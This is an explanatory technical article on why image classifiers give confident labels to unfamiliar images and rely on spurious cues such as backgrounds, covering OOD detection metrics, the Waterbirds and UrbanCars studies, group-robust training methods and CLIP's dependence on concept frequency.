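# Out-of-distribution objects: why vision models fall back on learned expectations, and how they can detect and decline unfamiliar images

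## What a classifier learns and what lies outside its training data

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list. Developers train a neural network to do this by running many labelled photographs through it and adjusting its internal numbers, called weights, until its labels mostly match the ones people supplied. The photographs and their labels are a sample from a larger population, called the training distribution. An image from that population is in-distribution, and an image from a different one is out-of-distribution, or OOD. Classifiers often receive OOD images in real use, but the usual design makes no provision for them, so the program still returns a label from its list.

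Verdigris, the green crust on weathered copper, is not among the 1,000 classes of ImageNet-1K, a widely used collection of about 1.2 million labelled training photographs. In *Natural Adversarial Examples*, Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019) gathered 2,000 images of things outside those classes, including verdigris and the sun's photosphere. ResNet-50, a common network, gave each image one of the 1,000 labels with high confidence, though none of those labels could be correct. The researchers kept only images that produced this result, so the collection shows that the failure happens but not how often.

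### From pixels to a label

A colour photograph scaled to 224 by 224 pixels is a grid of 150,528 numbers, three for each pixel. The network passes them through a series of layers, each of which computes new numbers from the previous layer's output. The last hidden layer produces the feature vector, which in ResNet-50 is a list of 2,048 numbers. Later steps get information about the image only from this list.

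The final layer then computes a raw score, called the logit, for each label. The logit for a class is the feature vector multiplied by that class's weights, plus a constant called the bias (*Inspecting class hierarchies in classification-based metric learning models*, 2023). Features in a real network rarely have tidy names, but suppose that a toy network has three labels and three features, which measure fur, snout length and straight edges, and that all its biases are zero.

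| Label | Weight on fur | Weight on snout | Weight on straight edges |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cat | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| Dog | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Truck | −1 | 0 | 2 |

The classifier represents a photograph of a dog as the feature vector (2, 1, 0), which means plenty of fur, some snout and no straight edges. The logits are 2 − 1 = 1 for cat, 2 + 1 = 3 for dog, and −2 for truck.

The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities. The textbook *Alice's Adventures in a Differentiable Wonderland* (2024) splits it into two steps. The first raises e to the power of each logit, which makes every number positive. Here e¹ is about 2.72, e³ is about 20.09 and e⁻² is about 0.14. The second step divides each of these by their total, about 22.9. This gives 0.118 for cat, 0.876 for dog and 0.006 for truck, so the program prints "dog".

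The same weights also classify a photograph of an aeroplane. The aeroplane has no fur, its nose looks slightly like a snout, and it has many straight edges, so its feature vector might be (0, 1, 2). The logits are then −3 for cat, −1 for dog and 4 for truck. Softmax gives the wrong label, truck, a probability of 0.992, which is higher than the probability it gave the correct label for the dog.

Two properties of softmax produce this. The probabilities always sum to one over the listed labels, so nothing is left for "none of these". And only the differences between logits matter. Logits of −10, −10 and −6 would mean evidence against all three labels, yet truck would still receive 0.96, the same as with logits of 0, 0 and 4. At most, a probability of 0.99 for truck could mean that *if* the picture shows a cat, a dog or a truck, it is almost certainly a truck. Even that can be too generous,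 because, as *Alice's Adventures* points out, training only pushes up the score of the correct class, so the output need not match the actual chance of being right, and in complex models the mismatch can be large.

An obvious fix is to add a fourth label, "anything else", but this requires training images for that label. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue that these images must resemble the unfamiliar inputs that arrive later, which nobody can predict in many applications. They also trace part of the problem to the features the network learns. Training a network to separate trucks from cars does not require it to learn the features that distinguish a dog from both.

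### Training on the average

The weights in the table were made up, but a real network's weights come from minimising a loss, a number that is large when the output is bad. The usual loss for classification is cross-entropy, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the correct label. The dog photograph above has a loss of 0.13 because the network gave the correct label a probability of 0.876. If the animal had been a cat, the correct label would have had a probability of only 0.118, and the loss would have been 2.13. Training changes the weights step by step to lower the average loss over all training images.

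A classifier is trained to reduce its average loss, so a tiny improvement on many common images can outweigh a large improvement on a few rare ones. Suppose that a training set has 10,000 images, ten of which show some rare object, and that the loss on each of the ten is 3.0. Learning to recognise the object well enough to reduce each of those losses to 0.1 lowers the average by 0.0029. Reducing the loss on each of the other 9,990 images by 0.003 lowers the average slightly more. If the two improvements require conflicting changes to the same weights, training therefore tends to favour the common images.

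They do not always compete, because a large network can often push the loss on all 10,000 images, including the ten, close to zero. But it may do so by memorising them. *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021), another textbook, compares this to a student who memorises last year's exam answers and gets a perfect score on the old questions, which is little evidence of how the student will do on new ones. Many rules fit ten images, and most of those rules fail on a new image.

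A low average loss is a good sign for future images only if those images come independently from the same distribution as the training images. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2021) call this the closed-world assumption in *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection*. They give the example of a food-classification app whose users upload selfies, which violates the assumption. A classifier with no way to reject the selfies labels each face as a dish.

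### Three kinds of unfamiliar image

People call very different kinds of images "unlike the training data". For the cat, dog and truck classifier, it is useful to distinguish at least these three.

| What arrives | Example | Term | Is the right label on the list? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A listed class, or a variety of it, with few training images | A hairless dog of a breed that appears four times in training | Long tail | Yes |
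| A listed class that looks different from the training images | A charcoal sketch of a dog | Covariate shift | Yes |
| An object of an unlisted class | An aeroplane | Semantic shift | No |

The long tail is the large number of classes, or combinations of object and setting, that each have few training images. Training coverage is the number of training images that show a given object, or a given object in a given setting. A hairless dog has poor coverage but still belongs to the training distribution. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark for recognising unfamiliar images, defines one distribution as OOD relative to another if practically all of its probability lies in regions where the other has practically none. Under this definition, rarity alone does not make an object OOD.

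Under covariate shift, the distribution of images, written P(x) in *ImageNet-OOD* (2023), differs between training and use, but P(y|x), the probability of each label given the image, stays the same. For example, a sketch of a dog still has the label "dog". Under semantic shift, the training and test classes do not overlap. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) treats the two shifts as separate axes and gives examples from driving, where a bicycle that belongs to no known category is a semantic shift and familiar categories at night are a covariate shift. Both shifts can occur in the same image, such as one showing that bicycle at night.

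The boundary between the long tail and covariate shift is less clear than it looks in the table. If a single training photograph shows a dog on a surfboard, dogs on surfboards are in the tail. If none does, the sample may have missed a combination that was possible in the original population, or the combination may have been absent from that population, and inspecting the training set cannot determine which.

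The term "OOD" can mislead because most research on detecting OOD images doesn't use it literally. A sketch of a dog is literally OOD for a classifier trained on photographs, since it comes from a different population, but most of this research counts it as in-distribution. *COOkeD* (2025) explains that a classifier should be able to label such an image, so flagging it would be a mistake. Zhang and colleagues say the same of a blurry image of a dog. Yang, Zhou and colleagues make an exception for high-risk work such as medical imaging, where a cautious model might reasonably reject any image that differs in any way from its training images.

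Some unlisted objects, called near-OOD, closely resemble the training classes, while others, called far-OOD, plainly do not. ImageNet contains triceratops, so a *Tyrannosaurus*, an example from Hendrycks and colleagues, is near-OOD. For a classifier of dog breeds, an unseen breed is near-OOD and a lorry is far-OOD. Researchers define the two groups differently. *OpenOOD* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2022), the first edition of the benchmark, calls a dataset near-OOD if it has only a semantic shift and far-OOD if it also has an obvious covariate shift. ImageNet's thousand classes are so varied that almost anything resembles one of them, so Zhang and colleagues grouped its test datasets by how hard they were for detectors rather than by meaning. *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) still uses that grouping. Near-OOD images are therefore harder to detect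 on ImageNet partly by definition.

### Spurious cues, core features and learned priors

Photographs of cows usually show them in green pastures. The pasture is a spurious cue, a feature that often occurs with a label in the training data but is not part of the object. Hendrycks and colleagues use this example to explain how a model can label an image "cow" mainly because of the grass. The loss does not reveal this, because it depends only on the probability the network assigns to the correct label, not on which features the network used. If 97 of every 100 cow photographs show grass, a network that relies on grass is penalised for it on only the other three.

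A core feature is a feature of the object itself that justifies the label. The pedals, frame and two wheels of a bicycle are core features, and they remain part of it in any setting. But which features are core depends on the label. For a classifier that sorts landscapes into meadow, desert and forest, the grass is the core feature and the cow is a spurious cue.

A learned prior is the probability a model assigns to each class before it takes the image into account, and it comes from frequencies in the training data. For example, a classifier trained on 900 images of dogs and 100 of foxes might be shown a blurred animal that fits a fox twice as well as a dog. The prior odds are nine to one for dog and the evidence is two to one for fox, so multiplying them gives odds of nine to two for dog, a probability of about 82%. The network doesn't carry out this multiplication as a separate step, but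 minimising the average loss pushes its output towards the same result. If the images carried no information, the output with the lowest average loss would be the training frequencies, 0.9 for dog and 0.1 for fox.

A prior can make a classifier's guesses more accurate. Where dogs outnumber foxes nine to one, "dog" is the better guess for a blurry image that could show either. In a fox sanctuary, the same prior causes mistakes, even though foxes look the same there. Yang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models*, call such a change in class frequencies label shift. This differs from the appearance of a class that the classifier has no label for. Priors can also be about what an object normally looks like. For example, a classifier may expect dogs to have four legs because nearly every dog in its training set does.

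### Reading AUROC and FPR@95

An OOD detector is a rule that gives each image a familiarity score and flags images that score below a threshold. Detectors compute this score in different ways. Users choose what to do with flagged images, and one option is abstention, which means declining to label the image and usually passing it to a person. AUROC and FPR@95 measure how well the scores separate familiar from unfamiliar images.

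| Images | Familiarity scores |
| --- | --- |
| Five in-distribution | 0.95, 0.90, 0.80, 0.70, 0.40 |
| Five OOD | 0.75, 0.60, 0.50, 0.30, 0.10 |

AUROC is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots the share of in-distribution images accepted against the share of OOD images accepted as the threshold moves. In *OpenOOD*, Yang and colleagues describe it more simply as the chance that a random in-distribution image scores higher than a random OOD image. Five images of each kind make 25 pairs. The in-distribution images at 0.95, 0.90 and 0.80 each score higher than all five OOD images, the one at 0.70 scores higher than four, and the one at 0.40 scores higher than two. The in-distribution image therefore scores higher in 21 of the 25 pairs, which gives an AUROC of 84%. Perfect separation would give 100% and guessing 50%.

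FPR@95, the false positive rate at 95%, is the share of OOD images accepted when the threshold is set to accept 95% of in-distribution images. Lower is better. With only five in-distribution images, accepting at least 95% means accepting all five, so the threshold has to drop to 0.40. The OOD images at 0.75, 0.60 and 0.50 also pass, so FPR@95 is 60%.

The same ten scores give an AUROC of 84%, which sounds respectable, and an FPR@95 of 60%, which sounds poor. FPR@95 depends heavily on the lowest-scoring familiar images. Raising just one score, from 0.40 to 0.78, lowers FPR@95 to 20% and raises AUROC to 96%.

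Neither figure reflects how common OOD images are in use. Suppose that 10 images in 1,000 are OOD and that a detector with an FPR@95 of 60% runs at that threshold. It flags 4 of the 10 OOD images and 5% of the other 990, or about 50, which is roughly a dozen false alarms for every OOD image it catches.

Papers also differ in which images they count as "positive". *OpenOOD*, by Yang and colleagues, uses the in-distribution images, as in the calculation above. Zhang and colleagues use the OOD images, so their FPR@95 is the share of in-distribution images that a detector wrongly flags when its threshold catches 95% of the OOD ones. For the ten scores, this gives an FPR@95 of 40% instead of 60%, while AUROC is 84% either way.

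## Waterbirds: how a background comes to decide the label

A classifier that recognises cows by their pasture is hard to study in ordinary photographs, because nobody controls how often cows and pasture appear together. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) built the Waterbirds dataset, described in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto new landscapes, so they could choose how often each kind of bird appeared over water or land. The classifier has to label each bird as a waterbird or a landbird.

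The birds come from the Caltech-UCSD Birds collection, which includes an outline of every bird. Seabirds and waterfowl, such as gulls, puffins and mallards, count as waterbirds, and all other species count as landbirds. The water backgrounds show oceans or lakes, and the land backgrounds show bamboo or broadleaf forest. In the training set, 95% of waterbirds and 95% of landbirds have the matching background, so the 4,795 images fall into four very unequal groups. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022) lists the four sizes but pairs them with the wrong groups. The table follows Sagawa and colleagues, who state that the smallest group, with 56 images, is waterbirds on land. The 95% split then determines which size belongs to each of the other three groups.

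| Group | Training images | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 73.0% |
| Landbird on water | 184 | 3.8% |
| Waterbird on land | 56 | 1.2% |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 22.0% |

In the test set, half of the landbirds are on water and half of the waterbirds are on land, so there are enough images of the rare combinations to measure accuracy on them. Worst-group accuracy is the lowest of the four groups' accuracies. Average accuracy weights the groups by their shares of the training set, so it estimates how the classifier would do on new images from the training distribution. A classifier that mislabeled every waterbird on land but labeled every other image correctly would still average 98.8%.

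Starting from ImageNet weights, Sagawa and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on Waterbirds in the usual way, by minimising the average loss. It labelled every training image correctly. On the test images, its average accuracy was 97.3%, but its worst-group accuracy was 60.0%. *Fisher-Glass Learning* (2026) reports the same pattern for a smaller network, training only a linear classifier on fixed ImageNet features. That classifier correctly labels 97.3% of landbirds on land but only 56.5% of waterbirds on land.

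### How far the background alone gets

Labeling images by background alone, "waterbird" over water and "landbird" over land, would be correct for 4,555 of the 4,795 training images, or 95.0%. Labeling every image "landbird" would be correct for 76.8%. But the background rule mislabels every bird in the two mismatched groups, so its worst-group accuracy is zero. Its unweighted accuracy on the test images is exactly 50%.

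Bayes' rule shows when the background should matter. Landbirds outnumber waterbirds by about 62 to 1 on land, and waterbirds outnumber landbirds by 5.7 to 1 on water. If the bird is too small or blurred to identify, the best answer is therefore "landbird" on land and "waterbird" on water. Evidence from the bird's appearance multiplies these odds, provided that appearance is independent of background within each kind of bird. The table gives the resulting probability that the bird is a waterbird.

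| How much the bird's appearance favours "waterbird" | On land | On water |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Not at all | 1.6% | 85.2% |
| 20 to 1 | 24.2% | 99.1% |
| 100 to 1 | 61.5% | 99.8% |

A waterbird on land needs evidence stronger than 62 to 1 to overcome the background, while a landbird on water needs only 5.7 to 1. A bird in a forest that looks 20 times more like a waterbird than a landbird should therefore still get the label "landbird". The higher threshold is one reason to expect waterbirds on land to be the worst group.

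Trained networks combine the two sources of evidence in a similar way. Kirichenko and colleagues found that a network's logits for a Waterbirds image are close to the sum of its logits for the bird alone and the background alone. Adding logits is equivalent to multiplying odds.

Using the background is not a mistake on images from the training distribution. But the background should matter less when the bird is clearer, and if the bird alone always determines the label, Bayes' rule implies that the background should have no effect. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur, 2020) showed that training produces classifiers that rely on the background even then. In one task, a linear classifier sorted handwritten digits into two classes, using features that separated the classes perfectly and an extra number that represented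 background colour. When the researchers reversed the link between colour and class in the test images, accuracy fell, and it fell further when the link had been stronger in training. They attribute this to two properties of the training data, called geometric skew and statistical skew.

### Geometric skew: exceptions are cheap to fit

A linear classifier computes its score the same way as the last layer of a network. Many sets of weights can fit the same training images. The max-margin classifier uses the set with the smallest norm (the square root of the sum of the squared weights) that still gives every training image a score of at least 1 for its correct label. Under some conditions, gradient descent, which lowers the loss step by step, approaches this classifier if it runs long enough.

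Suppose a classifier receives two numbers for each image. One measures how strongly the bird's appearance supports the correct label, and the other is +1 if the background supports the correct label and −1 if it supports the wrong one. The hardest images in the two kinds of group might have these values.

| Hardest training image | Bird | Background |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Among those with matching backgrounds | 0.25 | +1 |
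| Among those with mismatched backgrounds | 1 | −1 |

The bird supports the correct label in both images, so a classifier could ignore the background. It would then need a weight of 4 on the bird to bring the harder image's total to 1. But a weight of 1.6 on the bird and 0.6 on the background also works, since 0.4 + 0.6 = 1 for the first image and 1.6 − 0.6 = 1 for the second. The norm of these weights is about 1.7 instead of 4, so the max-margin classifier uses the background. It makes no mistakes in training, but if the bird with a score of 0.25 later appears on a mismatched background, the total is 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2, and the classifier gets it wrong.

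The example depends on the mismatched images being easier, which is reasonable to expect because a group of 1,057 waterbirds is more likely to include a very difficult one than a group of 56. Nagarajan and colleagues measured a related effect on handwritten digits and small photographs, where the norm needed to fit the training images from the object alone grew with the number of images. They suspect that larger samples include rarer and harder cases, but don't prove it.

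Their theorem says how much weight the background gets. Let r be the norm needed to fit only the exceptions from the object's features, divided by the norm needed to fit all the images that way. If the background takes the values +1 and −1, its weight w in the max-margin classifier satisfies

1 − 2√r ≤ w ≤ 1/r − 1.

In the example above, r is 1/4, so w must lie between 0 and 3, which it does. If there are so few exceptions that r is 0.04, w is at least 0.6. Reversing the background then lowers an image's score by at least 1.2, enough to turn a correct answer with a score of 1 into a wrong one. When the exceptions are as hard to fit as the whole training set, r is 1 and the upper limit is zero.

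### Statistical skew: early reliance fades slowly

Even if both groups contain equally hard images, gradient descent can produce a classifier that relies on the background. In the simplest case, the bird's number is always +1 for the correct label, while the background's is +1 in 95% of images and −1 in the other 5%. The max-margin classifier gives the background no weight in this case. In the analysis, gradient descent starts with all weights at zero and minimizes the loss e^(−score).

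At the start, all images have the same loss, so they pull equally hard on the weights. Every image pulls the bird's weight up. For the background's weight, 95% of images pull up and 5% pull down, leaving a net pull of 0.90. The first step therefore increases the background's weight almost as much as the bird's.

As training continues, the mismatched images have higher losses, so each one affects the background's weight more than a matching image does. The weight levels off when the opposing effects of the two groups balance, at half the natural logarithm of 0.95/0.05, or about 1.47. Training would give the background the same weight if it were the only evidence, even though the bird is enough to determine the label of every image in this dataset.

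The bird's weight grows more and more slowly, because smaller losses produce smaller steps. After 1,000 units of training time, the background's weight is still about 0.24 times the bird's, and after 1,000,000 units it is about 0.11 times. Nagarajan and colleagues prove more generally that, for linear classifiers on data without geometric skew, the background's relative influence shrinks only in proportion to 1/ln t, where t is training time, and is larger when more of the training backgrounds match the bird.

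To test this on neural networks, they needed data with statistical skew but no geometric skew. They made two copies of a set of images and added a spurious cue that matched the label in one copy and contradicted it in the other. They then duplicated the matching copy until it outnumbered the other ten to one. Duplicating images doesn't make any of them harder to fit, so the geometry stays the same. Networks trained on the unbalanced set still relied more on the cue, with both handwritten digits and small photographs.

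In these easy tasks, a linear classifier does not rely on the cue if its training data have neither skew. The proofs do not cover deep networks on real photographs, where Nagarajan and colleagues expect other causes. For example, a pasted bird might be partly hidden or look like the other kind of bird, which breaks their assumption that the object always determines the label.

### Simple cues, and cues from a handful of images

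Another explanation is simplicity bias, the tendency of neural networks to learn the simplest feature that predicts the label and neglect more complex ones. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020) tested this on artificial data in which a simple feature and several complex ones each determined the label. The researchers measured a feature's simplicity by how many straight pieces a decision boundary needs when it uses only that feature. Scrambling the simple feature reduced the networks' AUROC for telling the two classes apart to 50%, while scrambling all the complex ones left it at 100%.

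These networks did not need the complex features, because the simple one was always right. In Waterbirds the background is wrong for 5% of the training images, so a network that fits them all must also use something else. The evidence also depends partly on the test data. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) point out in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* that early demonstrations used semi-synthetic datasets because features are easier to define in them. They give a precise definition and prove the bias for networks with one hidden layer.

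*Norm-Hierarchy Transitions in Representation Learning* (2026) reports that a small convolutional network encodes the Waterbirds background at every level, from colour and texture up to the whole scene, rather than as one simple feature. The network's worst-group accuracy stayed between about 7% and 9% however strongly the researchers penalised large weights. According to the theory the paper tests, such penalties can make a network drop a spurious cue only if the cue and the core features require different weight norms, and in Waterbirds they did not.

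A network can learn a cue that appears in only a few training images. Yang, Chou and Chaudhuri (2022), in *Understanding Rare Spurious Correlations in Neural Networks*, added a fixed pattern to a few training images of one class in datasets of 50,000 or 60,000 images. They then added the pattern to the test images and measured the share whose predicted probability for that class rose by more than 0.1. When the pattern was strong random noise, one to three altered training images were enough to raise this share significantly. Accuracy on unaltered test images barely changed, so an ordinary test would have missed the problem. Small patterns, such as a square in one corner, generally had less effect.

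Random noise is an unusual cue, so the researchers also tested natural photographs, using a dataset that labels both the object and its context, such as autumn or water. In each trial, they removed all photographs with one context from the training set, then put back ten of them, all of one class. If the network learned the cue, it would tend to give that class's label to other objects in the same context. The ten photographs had a significant effect in five of nine trials. So a few examples can be enough for a network to learn a natural cue, though often they are not.

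Adding noise to the training images or penalising large weights weakened the planted patterns without removing them. Trying to delete the influence of the altered images after training did not work.

### Giving rare groups more weight

In the ordinary loss, the 3,498 landbirds on land carry about 62 times as much weight as the 56 waterbirds on land. One fix is to sample each group equally often during training. Another is group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO), which minimises the loss on the group where it is currently highest. In the table, n is the number of training images, n_g is the number in group g, and L_g is the average loss in that group. The results come from Sagawa and colleagues, who tuned all three methods similarly.

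| Method | What training minimises | Worst-group accuracy | Average accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary training | Sum of (n_g / n) × L_g | 63.7% | 97.0% |
| Equal sampling | Sum of ¼ × L_g | 88.0% | 95.1% |
| Group DRO | Largest L_g | 91.4% | 93.5% |

Group DRO keeps a weight for each group and raises it when the group's loss is high. Each training step scales its changes to the network by the weight of the image's group. Equal sampling fixes the weights in advance, which can be a poor guess because small groups are not always the hardest. In a task about pairs of sentences, accuracy on the worst group was 64.8% with equal sampling, 66.4% with ordinary training and 77.7% with group DRO.

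Bayes' rule predicts the drop in average accuracy. In the training distribution, the background was good evidence of an unclear bird's label, so a classifier that stops using it will get some of those birds wrong.

The choice of objective matters little if the network can memorise every training image. Once it has, the loss is close to zero in every group, so group DRO has nothing left to improve. With standard settings, group DRO's worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 76.9%. A much stronger penalty on large weights stopped the network from fitting every image and raised this to 84.6%.

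Under ordinary training, the same penalty reduced worst-group accuracy to 35.7% on the training images and 21.3% on the test images. The network could no longer memorise the exceptions, and it stopped fitting them because they contributed so little to the average loss.

Small groups also lose more accuracy between training and testing. For the penalised group DRO network, accuracy fell by 15.4 points in the smallest group and 1.0 in the largest. Sagawa and colleagues therefore added C/√n_g to each group's training loss, where n_g is the group's size and C is a tuned constant. This gives small groups more weight in training, and it raised worst-group accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5%.

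A cruder method discards images until all the groups are the same size. For Waterbirds, this leaves 56 images per group, or 224 in total. Worst-group accuracy still reaches 89.1% in the comparison by Kirichenko and colleagues, because the network was pretrained on ImageNet and doesn't have to learn visual features from 224 images alone.

Worst-group accuracy depends on which images remain as well as how many come from each group. *Mind the Tail* (2026), a study of how to choose a small training set, reports a worst-group accuracy of 52.3% for a random selection and 63.7% after correcting its group proportions. With those same proportions, choosing difficult images gave 52.2% and choosing easy ones gave 64.0%.

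### The bird features were already there

Kirichenko and colleagues propose a repair that retrains only the network's last layer. They first train the whole network in the ordinary way on the unbalanced data, then replace the last layer with a new one trained on a small set of images in which all four groups are equally common. Because this set is small, they use a penalty that lets the new layer drop many features altogether, and they average the weights learned from ten different balanced samples.

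Worst-group accuracy rose from 74.9% to 92.9%, while average accuracy fell from 98.1% to 94.2%. These results match or slightly beat those of group DRO, but small differences between the two papers mean little, because ordinary training also did better in these experiments than in those of Sagawa and colleagues.

A new last layer can only reweight features the network already computes, so its success implies that the network had learned features that distinguish the birds but gave them too little weight. Kirichenko and colleagues checked this by training networks with different shares of matching backgrounds and then testing them on birds against a plain grey background.

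| Matching backgrounds in training | Worst-group accuracy, land and water backgrounds | Worst-group accuracy, grey background |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| 100% | 38.4% | 94% |

The last row is the most surprising. That network never saw an exception in training, so it could have labelled every training image from the background alone, and it did very badly on the worst group of ordinary test images. But with the background removed, it recognised birds about as well as the network trained on balanced data.

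*Spatially Grounded Concept-Based Image Classification* (2025) separates bird and background in another way. It tests a different kind of classifier on 1,000 Waterbirds images, showing it only the regions the classifier had selected as foreground or only the rest of the image. With the foreground alone, worst-group accuracy rose from 70.5% to 78.1%. With the rest alone, accuracy was above 90% in two groups and between 30% and 35% in the other two. Guessing would give about 50%, so in those two groups the background led the classifier to the wrong label more often than not. The classifier chose the regions itself, so the split between bird and background may not be exact.

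The bird features may come mostly from ImageNet rather than Waterbirds, so Kirichenko and colleagues trained networks from scratch on images with an easy handwritten digit in the top half and a harder picture, which determined the label, in the bottom half. When the digit matched the label in every training image, the networks relied on it completely, and their worst-group accuracy was 0%. But a new linear classifier could still identify the harder picture from the networks' features with high accuracy when that picture was another digit or an item of clothing.

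It could not do so reliably when the harder picture was a car or a truck, unless the digit and the picture were mismatched in at least a few training images. So a network can learn features that it does not use, but it may not learn very complex ones at all if an easy cue always predicts the label, and in that case retraining the last layer cannot help.

The balance of groups in the new training images still matters. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (2025) varied the group proportions and found that average accuracy hardly changed, while worst-group accuracy could change substantially. Average accuracy alone is therefore a poor guide for choosing the proportions.

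### More than one cue

The makers of Waterbirds deliberately gave it one spurious cue, but real photographs have many, and blocking one may lead a network to rely more on another. To test this, Li, Evtimov and colleagues built the UrbanCars dataset, described in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*. Each image shows a car, a background and a second object. An "urban" car, such as a sedan, usually appears in a setting like an alley, beside an object like a fire hydrant. A "country" car, such as a truck, usually appears in a setting like a forest road, beside a cow or a horse.

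The background and the second object each match the label in 95% of the training images, independently of each other. Both match in 90.25% of images, only one matches in 9.5%, and neither matches in 0.25%. A classifier that uses only one of these cues is therefore right 95% of the time. Using both is no better, because when they disagree, each is equally likely to be right. If a repair stops the network from using the background, the network can switch to the second object without losing average accuracy.

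The same problem affects last-layer retraining. If someone balances the new images by background alone, the second object still matches the label in 95% of them, so using it still helps the new layer predict the label. Li, Evtimov and colleagues report that existing repairs reduced reliance on one cue while increasing it on another.

They also found an accidental cue in ImageNet. Many training photographs of cartons have a watermark in Chinese characters, and networks learned to associate the watermark with the carton label. When they put a similar watermark on all the validation images, ResNet-50's accuracy over the thousand classes fell from 76.1% to 49.4%. Accuracy fell by an average of 10.7 points over all the models they tested.

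The evidence that fixing one cue strengthens another is less clear here. One ResNet-50 was trained on images with altered textures to reduce its reliance on texture. The watermark raised its accuracy on cartons by 52 points, compared with 40 for the ordinary ResNet-50, which suggests a stronger link between the watermark and cartons. But its overall accuracy fell by only 17.3 points, compared with 26.7 for the ordinary model. ImageNet has only 50 validation images of cartons, so the difference between 40 and 52 points is six images.

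Balancing the groups for every cue would answer the objection in principle, but each new two-valued cue doubles the number of groups, and the rarest groups shrink quickly. If three independent cues each fail in 5% of images, all three fail in one image in 8,000. A training set the size of Waterbirds would probably contain no such image.

Li, Evtimov and colleagues instead propose altering the training images to disrupt each cue. They report that this handles several cues without strengthening others. The method doesn't require knowing which images contain which cue, but someone still has to list the cues. A test can also miss cues that nobody listed. As *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) notes, a good score on known cues does not show that the model now uses meaningful features. *MiMu* (2025), another method for handling several cues at once, also leaves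 open how the cues affect one another.

### Who supplies the group labels

Equal sampling and group DRO both require a background label for every training image. Waterbirds has these labels because researchers chose each background when they made the images. For ordinary photographs, someone has to suspect that a model relies on a particular cue and then label the images for it.

Retraining the last layer needs these group labels only for a small balanced set. Another method, Just Train Twice, trains a first network to find the rare images, then uses those images to guide a second network. In a comparison by Kirichenko and colleagues, it reached a worst-group accuracy of 86.7%. But it still used group labels on the validation set, the images held back for choosing settings, and they say virtually all such methods do.

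Those choices can have a large effect. Sagawa and colleagues found that ordinary training reached a worst-group accuracy of 6.7% after one pass through the training images and 60.0% after 300. They also deliberately balanced the validation set, and warn that tuning would be harder with a skewed one. *Peel, Don't Whack* (2026) therefore separates methods that stop after a fixed number of passes from those that choose when to stop by checking worst-group accuracy on labelled images.

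Newer work has not removed the need for labels. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) compared correction methods and found only one that could work without them. *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (2026) lists more methods that use no labels, but it lists last-layer retraining and Just Train Twice as depending on labelled validation images.

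This is because the pixels don't determine which part of a picture is the cue and which is the object. If the task were to label the landscape in Waterbirds instead of the bird, the bird would be the spurious cue in the same images. A method without group labels must therefore assume something about how cues differ from core features, for example that networks learn cues first.

Group DRO can help even when the labels for the spurious cue are imperfect. Sagawa and colleagues tested it on photographs of celebrities, where hair colour was the label and gender the spurious cue. When they replaced the gender labels with labels for lipstick and four irrelevant attributes, such as glasses, worst-group accuracy was 78.9%, compared with 86.7% with the gender labels and 37.8% with ordinary training. This large improvement over ordinary training still depended on someone making an approximate guess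 about the cue.

All of these repairs also depend on the harmful association coming from a training set that someone can rebalance. *Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (2026) tests a version of CLIP, a model that matches images to text, without training it on Waterbirds. Its average accuracy was 75.3% and its worst-group accuracy was 47.2%. Two methods that also need no Waterbirds labels raised worst-group accuracy to 59.2% and 64.9%. Some of the errors may occur because "landbird" is an unusual word to match with pictures. But if the background causes the rest, CLIP learned that association from its earlier training images, and rebalancing the 4,795 pictures in Waterbirds would not remove it.

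## Rare concepts and unusual backgrounds in web-scale training data

CLIP learns from captioned images collected from the web, and its larger versions use hundreds of millions of them. One network turns each image into a list of numbers, and another turns each caption into a list of the same length. Training makes an image's list more similar to its own caption's list and less similar to other captions' lists. To classify a picture, a user writes a caption such as "a photo of a puffin" for every label and picks the label whose caption has the list most similar to the picture's. This is called zero-shot classification because the user supplies no labelled examples.

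In another test on Waterbirds, CLIP again did worse on rare combinations. In *Perceptual Grouping in Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2022), a version trained on 400 million image-caption pairs correctly labelled 88.3% of waterbirds on water but only 70.1% of those on land. Waterbirds images are artificial, made by pasting birds onto backgrounds, so later researchers used real photographs. Some tested things that are rare on the web, and others tested common animals in unusual places.

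### What ten times more images buys

In *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) studied how a model's accuracy on a concept depends on how often the concept appears in its training set. They took 4,029 concepts, mostly names of objects, from 27 test datasets and searched for them in the training sets of ten CLIP models. They indexed every noun in the captions and ran the images through RAM++, an image-tagging network, counting a concept as present in an image if it received a probability above 0.7. A training pair counted only if the concept appeared in both the image and the caption, so a photograph of a tench captioned "look what I caught" would not count towards the total for "tench".

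The table gives their average accuracies for one network design, ViT-B/16, trained on three datasets of about 3, 12 and 400 million pairs.

| Training pairs showing the concept | CC-3M | CC-12M | LAION-400M |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 4.3% | 16.5% | 51.8% |
| 1–10 | 12.0% | 25.6% | 52.1% |
| 10–100 | 17.2% | 32.1% | 57.1% |
| 100–1,000 | 27.5% | 45.7% | 61.3% |
| 1,000–10,000 | 39.2% | 57.1% | 70.7% |

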